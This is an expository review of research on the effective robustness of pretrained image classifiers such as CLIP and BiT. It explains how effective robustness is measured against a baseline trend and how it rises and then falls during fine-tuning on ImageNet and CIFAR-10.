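# How the effective robustness of pretrained image models declines during fine-tuning

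## How effective robustness is measured and what pretrained models start with

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "parachute". Researchers usually build one by training a neural network on labelled photographs, then measure its accuracy, the share of pictures it gets right, on test photographs not used in training. ImageNet, the best-known dataset for this purpose, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Classifiers that score well on ImageNet's own test images do worse, often much worse, on pictures of the same classes collected in other ways, such as sketches, photographs of household objects lying at odd angles, or even a new batch of ordinary photographs. Machine learning researchers call such a change in the images a distribution shift.

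In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that lost far less accuracy under several of these shifts than earlier classifiers with the same ImageNet score. This advantage shrinks when practitioners fine-tune the model, or train it further on data for a particular task. Measuring the shrinkage takes care because fine-tuning also makes the model more accurate in general, and more accurate models tend to do better on unfamiliar images too. Effective robustness is the standard way to separate the two effects. It compares a model's accuracy under shift (on images of the same classes collected or created differently) with the accuracy one would expect under shift given its in-distribution accuracy (on test images from the same source as the fine-tuning data).

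### Pretraining, zero-shot classification and fine-tuning

Pretraining means training a network on a large, general dataset before adapting it to a task. For CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors of the same length. It trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, without a list of classes. Each step adjusts both encoders so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own text, and away from the vectors of the other texts in the batch.

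A pretrained model with an image encoder and a text encoder can classify images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes. For ImageNet, a user puts each of the 1,000 class names into a sentence such as "a photo of a goldfish", runs the sentences through the text encoder and stores the resulting vectors. The image encoder then turns a new picture into a vector, and the model predicts the class whose text vector is closest in direction. A model that classifies this way, without any training on the target dataset, is called a zero-shot model.

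This procedure has the same form as an ordinary classifier. Most image networks consist of a feature extractor, the layers that turn an image $x$ into a vector $g(x)$, and a head, a final linear layer with a weight matrix $W$ that turns the vector into one score per class, $g(x)^\top W$. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that the text vectors of the class names are the columns of $W$. So CLIP has a working ImageNet head built without any ImageNet labels. The head's accuracy depends on how the classes are worded. For example, ImageNet contains both the bird and the machine called "crane", and the name alone doesn't distinguish them. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy from the template alone, and another 3.5 from averaging the text vectors of 80 different templates. Their best model, ViT-L/14@336px (a large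 Vision Transformer that takes images 336 pixels wide), reached 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labelled examples.

When labelled examples are available, there are two common ways to use them. Linear probing trains only the head and keeps the feature extractor frozen. Full fine-tuning, also called end-to-end fine-tuning, trains all the weights. It usually gives higher accuracy on the target dataset, so most people who want a good classifier for one task choose it.

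### The shifted test sets

Most of the research on this subject uses five test sets that share classes with ImageNet, plus one that belongs to a smaller benchmark:

- ImageNetV2 is a repeat of the ImageNet test set, for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, drew 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and followed the original labelling procedure.
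- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), holds 30,000 artistic renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), holds 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 for each ImageNet class, from web searches for "sketch of" the class name.
- ObjectNet, the work of Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, holds 50,000 photographs of objects with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
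- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), holds the 7,500 unmodified photographs that remained after its makers threw out whatever a ResNet-50 got right.
- CIFAR-10.1 is a repeat, again by Recht and colleagues, of the test set of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures in ten classes, with 2,000 new images.

The repeats are the most instructive of these because their makers were trying not to create a shift. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 was still 11 to 14 points lower than on the original. Recht and colleagues favor the explanation that the new images are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. They had first suspected that a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, but the models with the best old scores also had the best new scores, and later models lost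 slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, which is the opposite of what over-tuning would produce.

All six sets contain natural shifts, meaning real images rather than test images that someone has blurred, added noise to or otherwise altered. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that zero-shot CLIP models are more robust than standard ImageNet models under natural shifts, but generally not on the rest of its benchmark. In what follows, "more robust" therefore means more robust to natural shifts.

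### The baseline trend

Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points under the shift while the first loses 5. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use this pair to argue that accuracy under shift is a poor measure of robustness, because a model can score higher on it just by being more accurate in general. They instead estimate the accuracy under shift of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy, and give credit only for accuracy above that level.

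This works because ordinary models are surprisingly uniform. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and fitted a curve to the 78 of them that had trained on the standard ImageNet data with no special robustness technique. For ImageNetV2 the curve passed almost exactly through the points. This is the baseline trend, written $\beta$: a function that takes in-distribution accuracy and returns the expected accuracy under shift. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

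$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{out}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}$ is in-distribution accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{out}}$ is accuracy under shift. The unit is percentage points. An ordinary model has $\rho$ near zero, and a model with $\rho = 5$ gets five more images in every hundred right than an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would.

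A straight line fits better if one first transforms the accuracies with the logit function, $\mathrm{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them, so the logit scale puts 98% and 99% much farther apart than 50% and 51%. A straight line through the raw percentages can also predict impossible accuracies. Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2 (1.11 times the ImageNet accuracy, minus 20.2 points) gives negative accuracies for any model below about 18% on ImageNet. It is already inaccurate for the weakest classifier among their main results, a method that predates modern networks. That classifier scores 35.1% on ImageNet and 24.1% on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts 18.8%. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri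 and colleagues (2021) found that a straight line for ImageNetV2 explains 98.4% of the variance between models on raw accuracies and 99.6% on the logit scale.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how reliable this trend is by training and testing more than 3,000 models. A line accounted for 99.6% of the variance across 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 99.5% across 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1. On CIFAR-10.2, another repeat of the CIFAR-10 test set, changing a network's size, regularisation, length of training or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods from before deep learning fell on the same line as modern networks.

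The same study found shifts without a usable trend. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse under shift. The images in ImageNet-A were selected using a ResNet-50, so weaker models score close to chance on it and stronger ones improve very fast. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit the curve in two pieces, with a bend at the ResNet-50's accuracy. The trend is empirical, so researchers have to check it for each pair of test sets, and effective robustness means little where it doesn't hold.

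Miller and colleagues also offer a toy model of why the line exists, and it happens to suggest why a pretrained network might leave it. Let each image be a vector in $d$ dimensions, equal to $+m$ or $-m$ depending on its class, plus random noise of size $\sigma$ in every dimension. A linear classifier with weight vector $w$ is then right with probability $\Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot m}{\sigma |w|}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply $m$ by a factor $s$, add a push of size $r$ in a random direction $u$, and multiply the noise by $t$. Undoing $\Phi$ on both accuracies (the probit scale, which looks much like the logit scale) gives

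$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{out}}) = \frac{s}{t}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}) + \frac{r}{t\sigma}\cdot\frac{w \cdot u}{|w|}.$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any vector chosen independently of it. If $w$ comes only from in-distribution data, the last term therefore nearly vanishes, and every classifier falls on one line with slope $s/t$. If the pretraining data contains information about $u$, for instance because it includes many sketches from the web, then $w$ can have a positive component along $u$, which makes the last term positive and puts the classifier above the line. Real images do not follow this simple model, but it gives a precise meaning to the idea that diverse pretraining data can provide robustness that more data of the same kind cannot.

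Before CLIP, almost nothing sat far above the line at high accuracy. Among the exceptions that Taori and colleagues single out are a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, with a surplus of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images, with 1.5. Another network, trained on 300 million images, had no surplus at all. (Surpluses on ImageNet-R could be much larger.)

They warn that a model can gain effective robustness even as its accuracy falls both with and without shift, provided that it falls more slowly under shift. They therefore propose also reporting relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a technique causes. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but were 8.5 points less accurate under shift than the same kind of network without that training.

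### A worked example on ImageNetV2

Andreassen and colleagues publish the constants of their fit for ImageNetV2:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{new accuracy}) = 0.9225 \cdot \mathrm{logit}(\text{original accuracy}) - 0.4896.$$

That makes it easy to compute the effective robustness of any model with known scores on both test sets. The calculation below combines these constants with accuracies from other papers and is not quoted from any of them.

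In Wortsman and colleagues' evaluation, zero-shot CLIP (the ViT-L/14@336px model) scores 76.6% on ImageNet and 70.5% on ImageNetV2. The log odds of a correct answer on ImageNet are ln(0.766/0.234), or about 1.186. Multiplying by 0.9225 and subtracting 0.4896 gives 0.604, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64.7%. The trend therefore predicts that an ordinary model with this ImageNet score would get 64.7% on ImageNetV2, and CLIP scores 5.8 points higher. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet, the same model scores 86.2% on ImageNet and 76.8% on ImageNetV2. The trend predicts 76.9% on ImageNetV2, so the model no longer scores above it.

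| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Trend predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161, trained on ImageNet only | 77.1 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 64.7 | +5.8 |
| CLIP, linear probing | 85.4 | 75.9 | 75.8 | +0.1 |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 76.9 | −0.1 |

The DenseNet, an ordinary network from Recht and colleagues' collection, illustrates the trend. It scores half a point higher than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but more than five points lower on ImageNetV2. The linear probing scores come from Radford and colleagues.

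With 10,000 test images, sampling error gives accuracies in this range a 95% interval of a little under one point in either direction. A surplus of 5.8 points is far outside that interval, but surpluses of +0.1 and −0.1 are indistinguishable from zero and from each other.

The figures for the adapted models have another source of uncertainty beyond sampling error. Andreassen and colleagues' fit is based on Recht and colleagues' collection, whose most accurate ImageNet model scored 82.9%, so the prediction at 86.2% is an extrapolation. A cruder straight line through the raw accuracies predicts only 75.5% at that point, which would leave the fine-tuned model a surplus of 1.3 points. That line fits the data less well, so the logit figure is probably more reliable. Most of the 5.8 points disappear on either calculation, but "gone" should probably be read as "gone to within a point or so".

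Effective robustness can decline even when accuracy under distribution shift rises. Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% on ImageNet and from 70.5% to 76.8% on ImageNetV2. An ordinary model with the same improvement on ImageNet would have gained about 12 points on ImageNetV2, whereas CLIP gained about 6.

### CLIP before and after fitting to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP models on seven natural shifts: the five ImageNet shift sets and two sets of video frames. Every model lay well above the baseline trend, and the models cut the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. A later analysis, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), shows the same pattern in average accuracy on the five ImageNet shift sets.

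They then fitted a new head to CLIP's frozen features with the ImageNet training data. This is linear probing, which later accounts sometimes fail to distinguish from full fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they compare to roughly three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy improved clearly on ImageNetV2, the set that most resembles ImageNet, but fell by 2 to 5 points on the other four ImageNet shift sets. On average, the gain in effective robustness disappeared almost entirely.

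Effective robustness fell steadily as heads were trained on more ImageNet data, with the amount doubling from 1 to 128 labelled images per class. A head trained on about 16 images per class matched the zero-shot head's accuracy on ImageNet, but the zero-shot head was still notably more robust. Effective robustness can therefore decline without any change to the features and without much data.

Part of the zero-shot advantage, though, comes from the freedom to choose the model's classes. A zero-shot head is made from class names, so one can write a new head for each test set using that set's own names. An ordinary ImageNet model can only predict its fixed 1,000 classes, which someone must then map to the test set's classes. For the class "person" in one of the video sets, the mapping pools the scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Custom heads raised CLIP's average effective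 robustness by 5 points, nearly all of it on a few test sets. They are convenient, but this gain is weak evidence of how well zero-shot models handle unfamiliar images, and comparisons are cleaner when both models use the same classes.

Radford and colleagues did not conclude that training on ImageNet makes models fragile, because CLIP differs from earlier models in its data, size and use of language as well as in being zero-shot. They also said they did not know whether the pattern would hold for full fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues tested whether language was necessary, using a network with no text encoder that had been trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million labelled images. They matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand so that the network could classify zero-shot. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2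 was about the same, so language is evidently not necessary for effective robustness. They also tracked effective robustness epoch by epoch during fine-tuning and found that it rises before it falls.

Pretraining also does not guarantee effective robustness. Miller and colleagues tested networks pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10. The networks departed from the baseline trend when used zero-shot but followed it after being fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuned networks also followed the trend on satellite images, but on wildlife camera photographs they followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

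### Is a baseline fitted on ImageNet fair to other models?

The most serious objection to this measure is that its horizontal axis, ImageNet accuracy, favours models trained on ImageNet. A model trained on other data lacks that advantage, so its ImageNet score understates how good it is in general. The trend then predicts too low an accuracy for it under shift, and the amount by which it beats that prediction is counted as effective robustness. On this view, at least part of zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness is an artefact of measuring its baseline accuracy on a dataset it was not trained on.

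Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the same models can rank differently in robustness depending on which accuracy is on the horizontal axis. They trained one group of models on ImageNet and another on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, and tested both on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models looked more robust when the axis showed ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when it showed accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

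Their correction predicts accuracy under shift from two in-distribution accuracies at once, one for each training source:

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\left(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\right).$$

The baseline becomes a plane instead of a line, fitted to about a hundred models, including some trained on mixtures of the two sources. YFCC and LAION (another web collection of captioned images) have no class labels, so their test sets were made by matching captions to ImageNet class names.

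When Shi and colleagues measured effective robustness against the plane instead of the single line, the average for CLIP models they had trained on 15 million LAION pairs fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. The average covers four shift sets and leaves out ImageNet-A because of its odd behaviour. On ImageNet-R, the line explained only 22% of the variance between models, while the plane explained 98%. For larger LAION models trained by others, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models do not have better effective robustness than standard classifiers.

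That conclusion is probably right for the models they could test. But the method requires a test set that matches the pretraining data, and OpenAI has not published CLIP's, so the corrected version of the +5.8 above is unknown. Even if the surplus vanishes after correction, the DenseNet comparison still holds, and someone choosing between two classifiers with the same ImageNet score who expects unfamiliar images should take the zero-shot one. The correction undermines only the idea that CLIP resists shift more than one would expect from its broader training data.

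This objection also applies when comparing one model before and after fine-tuning, because training on ImageNet gives the model an advantage on ImageNet that it lacked before. It therefore affects the starting point, and hence the size of the decline. Shi and colleagues' figures suggest that the effect could be large. On the usual measure, CLIP models that they had pretrained on LAION and then fine-tuned averaged −1.3 points, against 6.0 for their zero-shot LAION models, which is the familiar collapse. On the corrected measure, the fine-tuned models averaged 2.0 and the zero-shot models 0.0, so the collapse disappeared. Their YFCC models still showed a small decline on that measure, from 0.8 to −0.3. These figures are not conclusive, because they are averages over groups that may contain different models, with spreads of a point or more. But they suggest a modest reading of the decline, in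 which fine-tuning raises ImageNet accuracy a great deal and accuracy elsewhere by much less, or not at all.

The objection doesn't apply to some comparisons. When linear probing lowers CLIP's accuracy on sketches or renditions, the model has become worse at classifying them, whichever baseline is used. And if two fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model have the same ImageNet accuracy, the trend predicts the same accuracy under shift for both, so the difference in their effective robustness is just the difference in their actual accuracy under shift.

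## How effective robustness rises and falls over the course of fine-tuning

The comparisons so far are between a model before fine-tuning and the same model afterwards. Andreassen and colleagues at Google Research measured effective robustness during fine-tuning, after every epoch (one pass through the training images). Effective robustness rises at first, peaks well before the model is fully trained and then declines, in many cases to zero.

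### Networks, datasets and controls

The study covers two groups of networks. The first is BiT (Big Transfer), a family of ResNets in three sizes. Each model is pretrained on one of three datasets: ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes; the larger ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in about 21,800 classes; or JFT, which has 300 million images. The second group is six PyTorch networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ranging from AlexNet, a 2012 design, to the much larger Wide-ResNet-50-2. Andreassen and colleagues picked these six from a longer list because they spanned the widest range of effective robustness, so they are not a typical sample.

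The team fine-tuned the BiT models on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and the PyTorch networks on CIFAR-10 only. The shifted test set was CIFAR-10.1 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNetV2 for ImageNet. They also tested the largest JFT model on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. As controls, they trained networks of the same designs from random initial weights. Most results average five runs, but the BiT controls, which take a lot of compute to train, had one run each.

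### The rise and the fall

A network with a newly added head guesses at random on both test sets, so its effective robustness starts near zero. Zero-shot CLIP is an exception because its head works from the beginning. As the new head learns the classes, accuracy under shift rises faster than the baseline trend predicts, so effective robustness grows. It peaks in the middle of fine-tuning and then gradually shrinks. Both accuracies keep rising during this decline, so the decline is visible only when they are compared with the baseline trend.

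All the pretrained networks followed this path. The randomly initialised controls had no significant effective robustness at any point in training, though they passed through the same middling accuracies. If every half-trained network beat the baseline trend, the controls would have beaten it too.

At the peak, the best pretrained models match the effective robustness of zero-shot CLIP, but they are not very accurate. When Andreassen and colleagues ranked their models by ImageNet accuracy, the largest JFT model was just below AlexNet at its peak and near the top at the end of training. Stopping at the peak would therefore preserve effective robustness but leave the model too inaccurate for most uses.

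Early stopping looks better when training data are scarce. In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) fine-tuned the image encoder of a CLIP model on 16 images per ImageNet class. The checkpoints from epochs 3 to 7 beat the last one on ImageNet and, by a wider margin, on the shifted test sets. This is ordinary overfitting to a small training set, in which accuracy itself falls, whereas in the Google experiments only effective robustness fell.

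But it is hard to find a good checkpoint without test data. Wang and colleagues tried using images retrieved from the web as a validation set, but accuracy on those images fell as fine-tuning went on, so selecting by that accuracy would mean using the model without fine-tuning. They instead score each checkpoint by the harmonic mean of the accuracy it has gained on the training images and the accuracy it has preserved on the retrieved ones. In their main example, the checkpoint with the best score is epoch 3.

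Effective robustness doesn't always fall to zero. Andreassen and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model, the largest BiT network pretrained on JFT, on three shifted sets. Its effective robustness vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet at the end of training. They note that accuracy on both of these sets levelled off at around 60%, but don't know why the sets differ. Taori and colleagues had seen the same pattern among fully trained models, so it is probably not specific to this network. One possible reason is that ordinary models lose much more accuracy on ImageNet-R's artistic renditions and ObjectNet's oddly placed objects than on ImageNetV2, which leaves a pretrained model more room to stay above the trend even at high ImageNet accuracy.

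### How the surplus can shrink while accuracy under shift grows

An example with numbers makes the decline less mysterious. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, Andreassen and colleagues fitted the baseline trend

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{new accuracy}) = 0.8318 \cdot \mathrm{logit}(\text{original accuracy}) - 0.4736.$$

The table applies this fit to a hypothetical pretrained network at four points during fine-tuning. The accuracies in the first two columns are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them. The "No-loss surplus" column gives the effective robustness of a model that lost no accuracy under the shift.

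| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Trend predicts | Effective robustness | No-loss surplus | Share of it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 30.8 | +4.2 | 9.2 | 46% |
| 75 | 67 | 60.8 | +6.2 | 14.2 | 44% |
| 85 | 76 | 72.5 | +3.5 | 12.5 | 28% |
| 95 | 88 | 87.8 | +0.2 | 7.2 | 2% |

Between the last two rows, accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 rises by 12 points, but the accuracy predicted by the trend rises by 15.3 points, so the surplus drops from 3.5 points to 0.2. CLIP's surplus on ImageNetV2 similarly shrank while its accuracy there rose.

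The trend gets harder to beat as accuracy rises because its slope increases. One additional point on CIFAR-10 predicts about 0.7 points on CIFAR-10.1 when CIFAR-10 accuracy is around 40%, but about 1.9 points when it is around 95%. Ordinary models lose a lot of accuracy under shift in the middle of the range, but the two accuracies have to meet at 100%, so the trend must steepen near the top. A pretrained network that gained one point on CIFAR-10.1 for every point on CIFAR-10 would therefore gain effective robustness in the first half of training and lose it in the second.

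Part of the peak comes from the definition of effective robustness, as Andreassen and colleagues point out in an appendix. Even for a perfectly robust model, one that is equally accurate with and without distribution shift at every stage, effective robustness would rise and then fall. They therefore also plotted each model's effective robustness as a share of what a perfectly robust model would have. On that measure the peak moves or disappears, and the pretrained models' robustness mostly declines throughout fine-tuning.

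They make the same point with a "mixed classifier", which chooses at random, for each image, whether to use a weak or a strong ordinary model. Its accuracies on the two test sets lie on a straight line between those of the two models, and the baseline trend curves below that line. With the CIFAR-10 fit, an even mixture of ordinary models at 40% and 95% would score 67.5% on CIFAR-10 and 59.3% on CIFAR-10.1, where the trend predicts 53.4%, so random mixing alone would produce nearly six points of effective robustness.

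A surplus at middling accuracy is thus weaker evidence of real robustness than the same surplus at high accuracy, but it is still some evidence, since the randomly initialised controls had no such surplus. The fall in effective robustness is better established than the rise, because the fall appears in both the raw surplus and the share, while the rise appears clearly only in the raw surplus.

### Other measures, other curves

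Whether robustness rises or falls during training can depend on how it is defined. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes while making them imitate a pretrained teacher's attention maps, which represent how the network relates parts of an image to each other. He measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy under shift to in-distribution accuracy. Over 15 runs, this ratio rose with the length of training, with a correlation of 0.978. When he recomputed robustness as a surplus over a fitted baseline, the correlation became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models the baseline included.

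The imaginary network in the table behaves the same way, with its ratio rising from 0.88 in the first row to 0.93 in the last. Ponnock's networks started from random weights and his baselines used at most 24 models, so we can learn little about fine-tuning from his experiment. But it does show that "robustness improves with training" and "robustness declines with training" can both be true of the same runs.

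Raw accuracy under shift changes differently from effective robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned it on one style of image, such as clip art. They tested it on other styles every 200 training steps at first and less often later. Accuracy on these other styles rose, levelled off below in-distribution accuracy and fell only slightly after training had converged.

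Accuracy on adversarial images, which an attacker has subtly altered to cause mistakes, rose and fell much more sharply. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday object photographs, it reached about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness have different mechanisms. They didn't fit a baseline trend, so their results for image styles are compatible with a decline in effective robustness but can't confirm one.

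### The surplus vanished with frozen features

For the pretrained BiT models, Andreassen and colleagues trained only the head. Since BiT models were the only pretrained networks they fine-tuned on ImageNet, all of the ImageNet curves above come from linear probing, even though the paper calls the procedure fine-tuning. (Its definition of the word covers both.)

Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 therefore disappeared even though the pretrained features did not change, so damage to the features, which full fine-tuning can cause, cannot explain the loss. At the end of training, the features still contained the information that had supported the more robust classifier midway through, but the head weighted it differently. This fits well with Radford and colleagues' finding that CLIP's effective robustness almost vanished after linear probing.

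Training all the weights did not avoid the decline either. The team fine-tuned the six PyTorch networks on CIFAR-10 both ways, training only the head or all the weights, and found about the same effective robustness in each case. As usual, full fine-tuning ended at a higher CIFAR-10 accuracy. This comparison covers only the mild shift of CIFAR-10.1, so it doesn't show whether the two methods are equally harmful for sketches or unusual viewpoints.

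Other training choices also made little difference. The curve kept its shape with learning rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error gave a very similar curve, with a somewhat higher peak in the one comparison the researchers ran. They doubt the higher peak would hold up in general.

### What raises the peak

Peak effective robustness depends much more on the network and the data than on the training settings. Larger BiT models peak higher than smaller ones on both ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, and among the PyTorch networks, Wide-ResNet-50-2 peaks higher than AlexNet.

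Pretraining data have a similar effect. For the two larger BiT sizes, peak effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 was lowest after pretraining on ImageNet-1k and highest after JFT. These datasets differ in variety as well as size, so Andreassen and colleagues also used models pretrained on random subsets of JFT, from 1.28 million to 128 million images. The peak rose with the number of images up to 32 million and then flattened. They suspect this happened because the number of pretraining steps was fixed, which would have kept the models from making full use of the larger subsets.

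More data of the same kind as the fine-tuning set apparently doesn't increase effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues note that Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet of different sizes and found that size had no effect on it. The extra pretraining images probably help because they come from a different source than the fine-tuning set.

The one exception to the pattern is the smallest BiT model pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Its effective robustness peaked higher than that of same-sized models pretrained on more data and larger models pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The team had not pretrained the model themselves and couldn't tell whether this was a real effect of combining a small network with a small dataset or an accident of how that model was trained.

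An intermediate training stage lowers peak effective robustness. BiT models that were trained on ImageNet-1k between ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10 peaked about one point lower than those that went straight from ImageNet-21k to CIFAR-10. Many of the pretrained models that people download have already had this extra round on ImageNet-1k, so they have lost some effective robustness before the user starts fine-tuning, and replacing the head doesn't restore it.

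Effective robustness also depends on the difficulty of the fine-tuning images. Andreassen and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10's training images with a published difficulty score and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on 5,000 of them, taking the hardest, the easiest or a random 500 from each class. Training on the hardest images gave the highest effective robustness but a lower final accuracy on CIFAR-10 than training on random ones. The effect also appeared in networks without pretraining, so it is at least partly independent of pretraining. They suggest that hard CIFAR-10 images may resemble CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers had found to contain harder examples, or may simply be more varied. They ran each condition only once, so small differences between conditions mean little.

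A higher peak in effective robustness during fine-tuning does not guarantee a better final model. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) observed strong catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training, in models pretrained on large datasets. Large and varied pretraining data may make a model more robust at first but also leave it with more robustness to lose during fine-tuning.

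### Robust models make different mistakes

The baseline trend exists partly because ordinary classifiers get mostly the same images right. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, turned this observation into a proof. Their central quantity is the dominance probability. For two models $f_i$ and $f_j$, where $f_j$ is at least as accurate overall, it is the probability that the weaker model is right on an image that the stronger one gets wrong:

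$$P(f_i(x) = y \ \text{ and } \ f_j(x) \neq y).$$

Suppose this probability is zero for every pair among three models that score 60%, 70% and 80%. The second model then gets every image right that the first does, plus another tenth of the images, and the third adds a further tenth. A distribution shift changes how common each of these groups of images is. If it changes the two added groups by similar factors, the two gains in accuracy stay in about the same proportion, and the three models stay close to a line.

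Mania and Sra calculate that, under a shift as mild as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, three models with these accuracies and zero dominance probability can deviate from a line by at most 5.5 points. If the three models made their mistakes independently, the dominance probabilities would be between 0.12 and 0.18. An equally mild shift could then put the middle model 16 points off the line, and even below the weakest model. Real ImageNet models are much closer to having zero dominance probability. Across all pairs of 66 such models, the dominance probability was always below 0.09, and it was below 0.05 in 76% of pairs.

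A model well off the line must therefore violate one of the two assumptions, either because its dominance probabilities are high or because the shift is not mild in the required sense. Andreassen and colleagues checked both. The shift still looked mild when they included the robust models, with 99.8% of the relevant events inside Mania and Sra's bounds. But the largest JFT model at its peak and zero-shot CLIP both had higher dominance probabilities than any ordinary model in the collection. By the end of fine-tuning, the JFT model's values looked much like those of the ordinary models.

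CLIP with a trained linear head complicates this account. Its effective robustness was about zero, below the roughly one point that the fully trained JFT model kept, yet its dominance probabilities were still higher than those of ordinary models. The proof shows only that similar models must lie near a line, so this result doesn't contradict it. A model apparently must make unusual predictions to leave the trend on ImageNetV2, but making them is not enough. The team suggest that CLIP's unusual predictions may come from its text-based training.

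They also looked for images that only the robust models could classify. Every ordinary model in the collection misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. The best BiT model pretrained on JFT got 10% of these right, or 237 images, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would have produced two or three correct answers. The 237 images were spread over 198 classes, with no more than three in any class. Andreassen and colleagues inspected all of them by hand and found no pattern.

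They think ordinary models share a scale of difficulty. Nearly all of these models get the easy images right, and only the more accurate ones get the harder images right. Models with effective robustness seem to follow a different scale, on which some images that are hard for ordinary models are fairly easy. The suggested cause is varied pretraining data, which could include examples quite unlike anything in the fine-tuning set. On this view, fine-tuning on ImageNet moves a model towards the common scale. The convergence of the JFT model's predictions supports this, but the 237 images show no visible pattern, so it is unclear what the different scale consists of.

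### Attempts to keep the surplus

If effective robustness declines because the model forgets what it learned in pretraining, then mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data should help. The standard way to do this is with a replay buffer. Andreassen and colleagues tried it with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The network had a separate head for each dataset, and they trained it on 1, 10 or 100 ImageNet batches for every CIFAR-10 batch.

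Replay prevented most of the forgetting. Without it, the network's ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39% by the time CIFAR-10 accuracy reached 92%, while with replay it was still 63% at the end of training. But effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 declined just as it had without replay.

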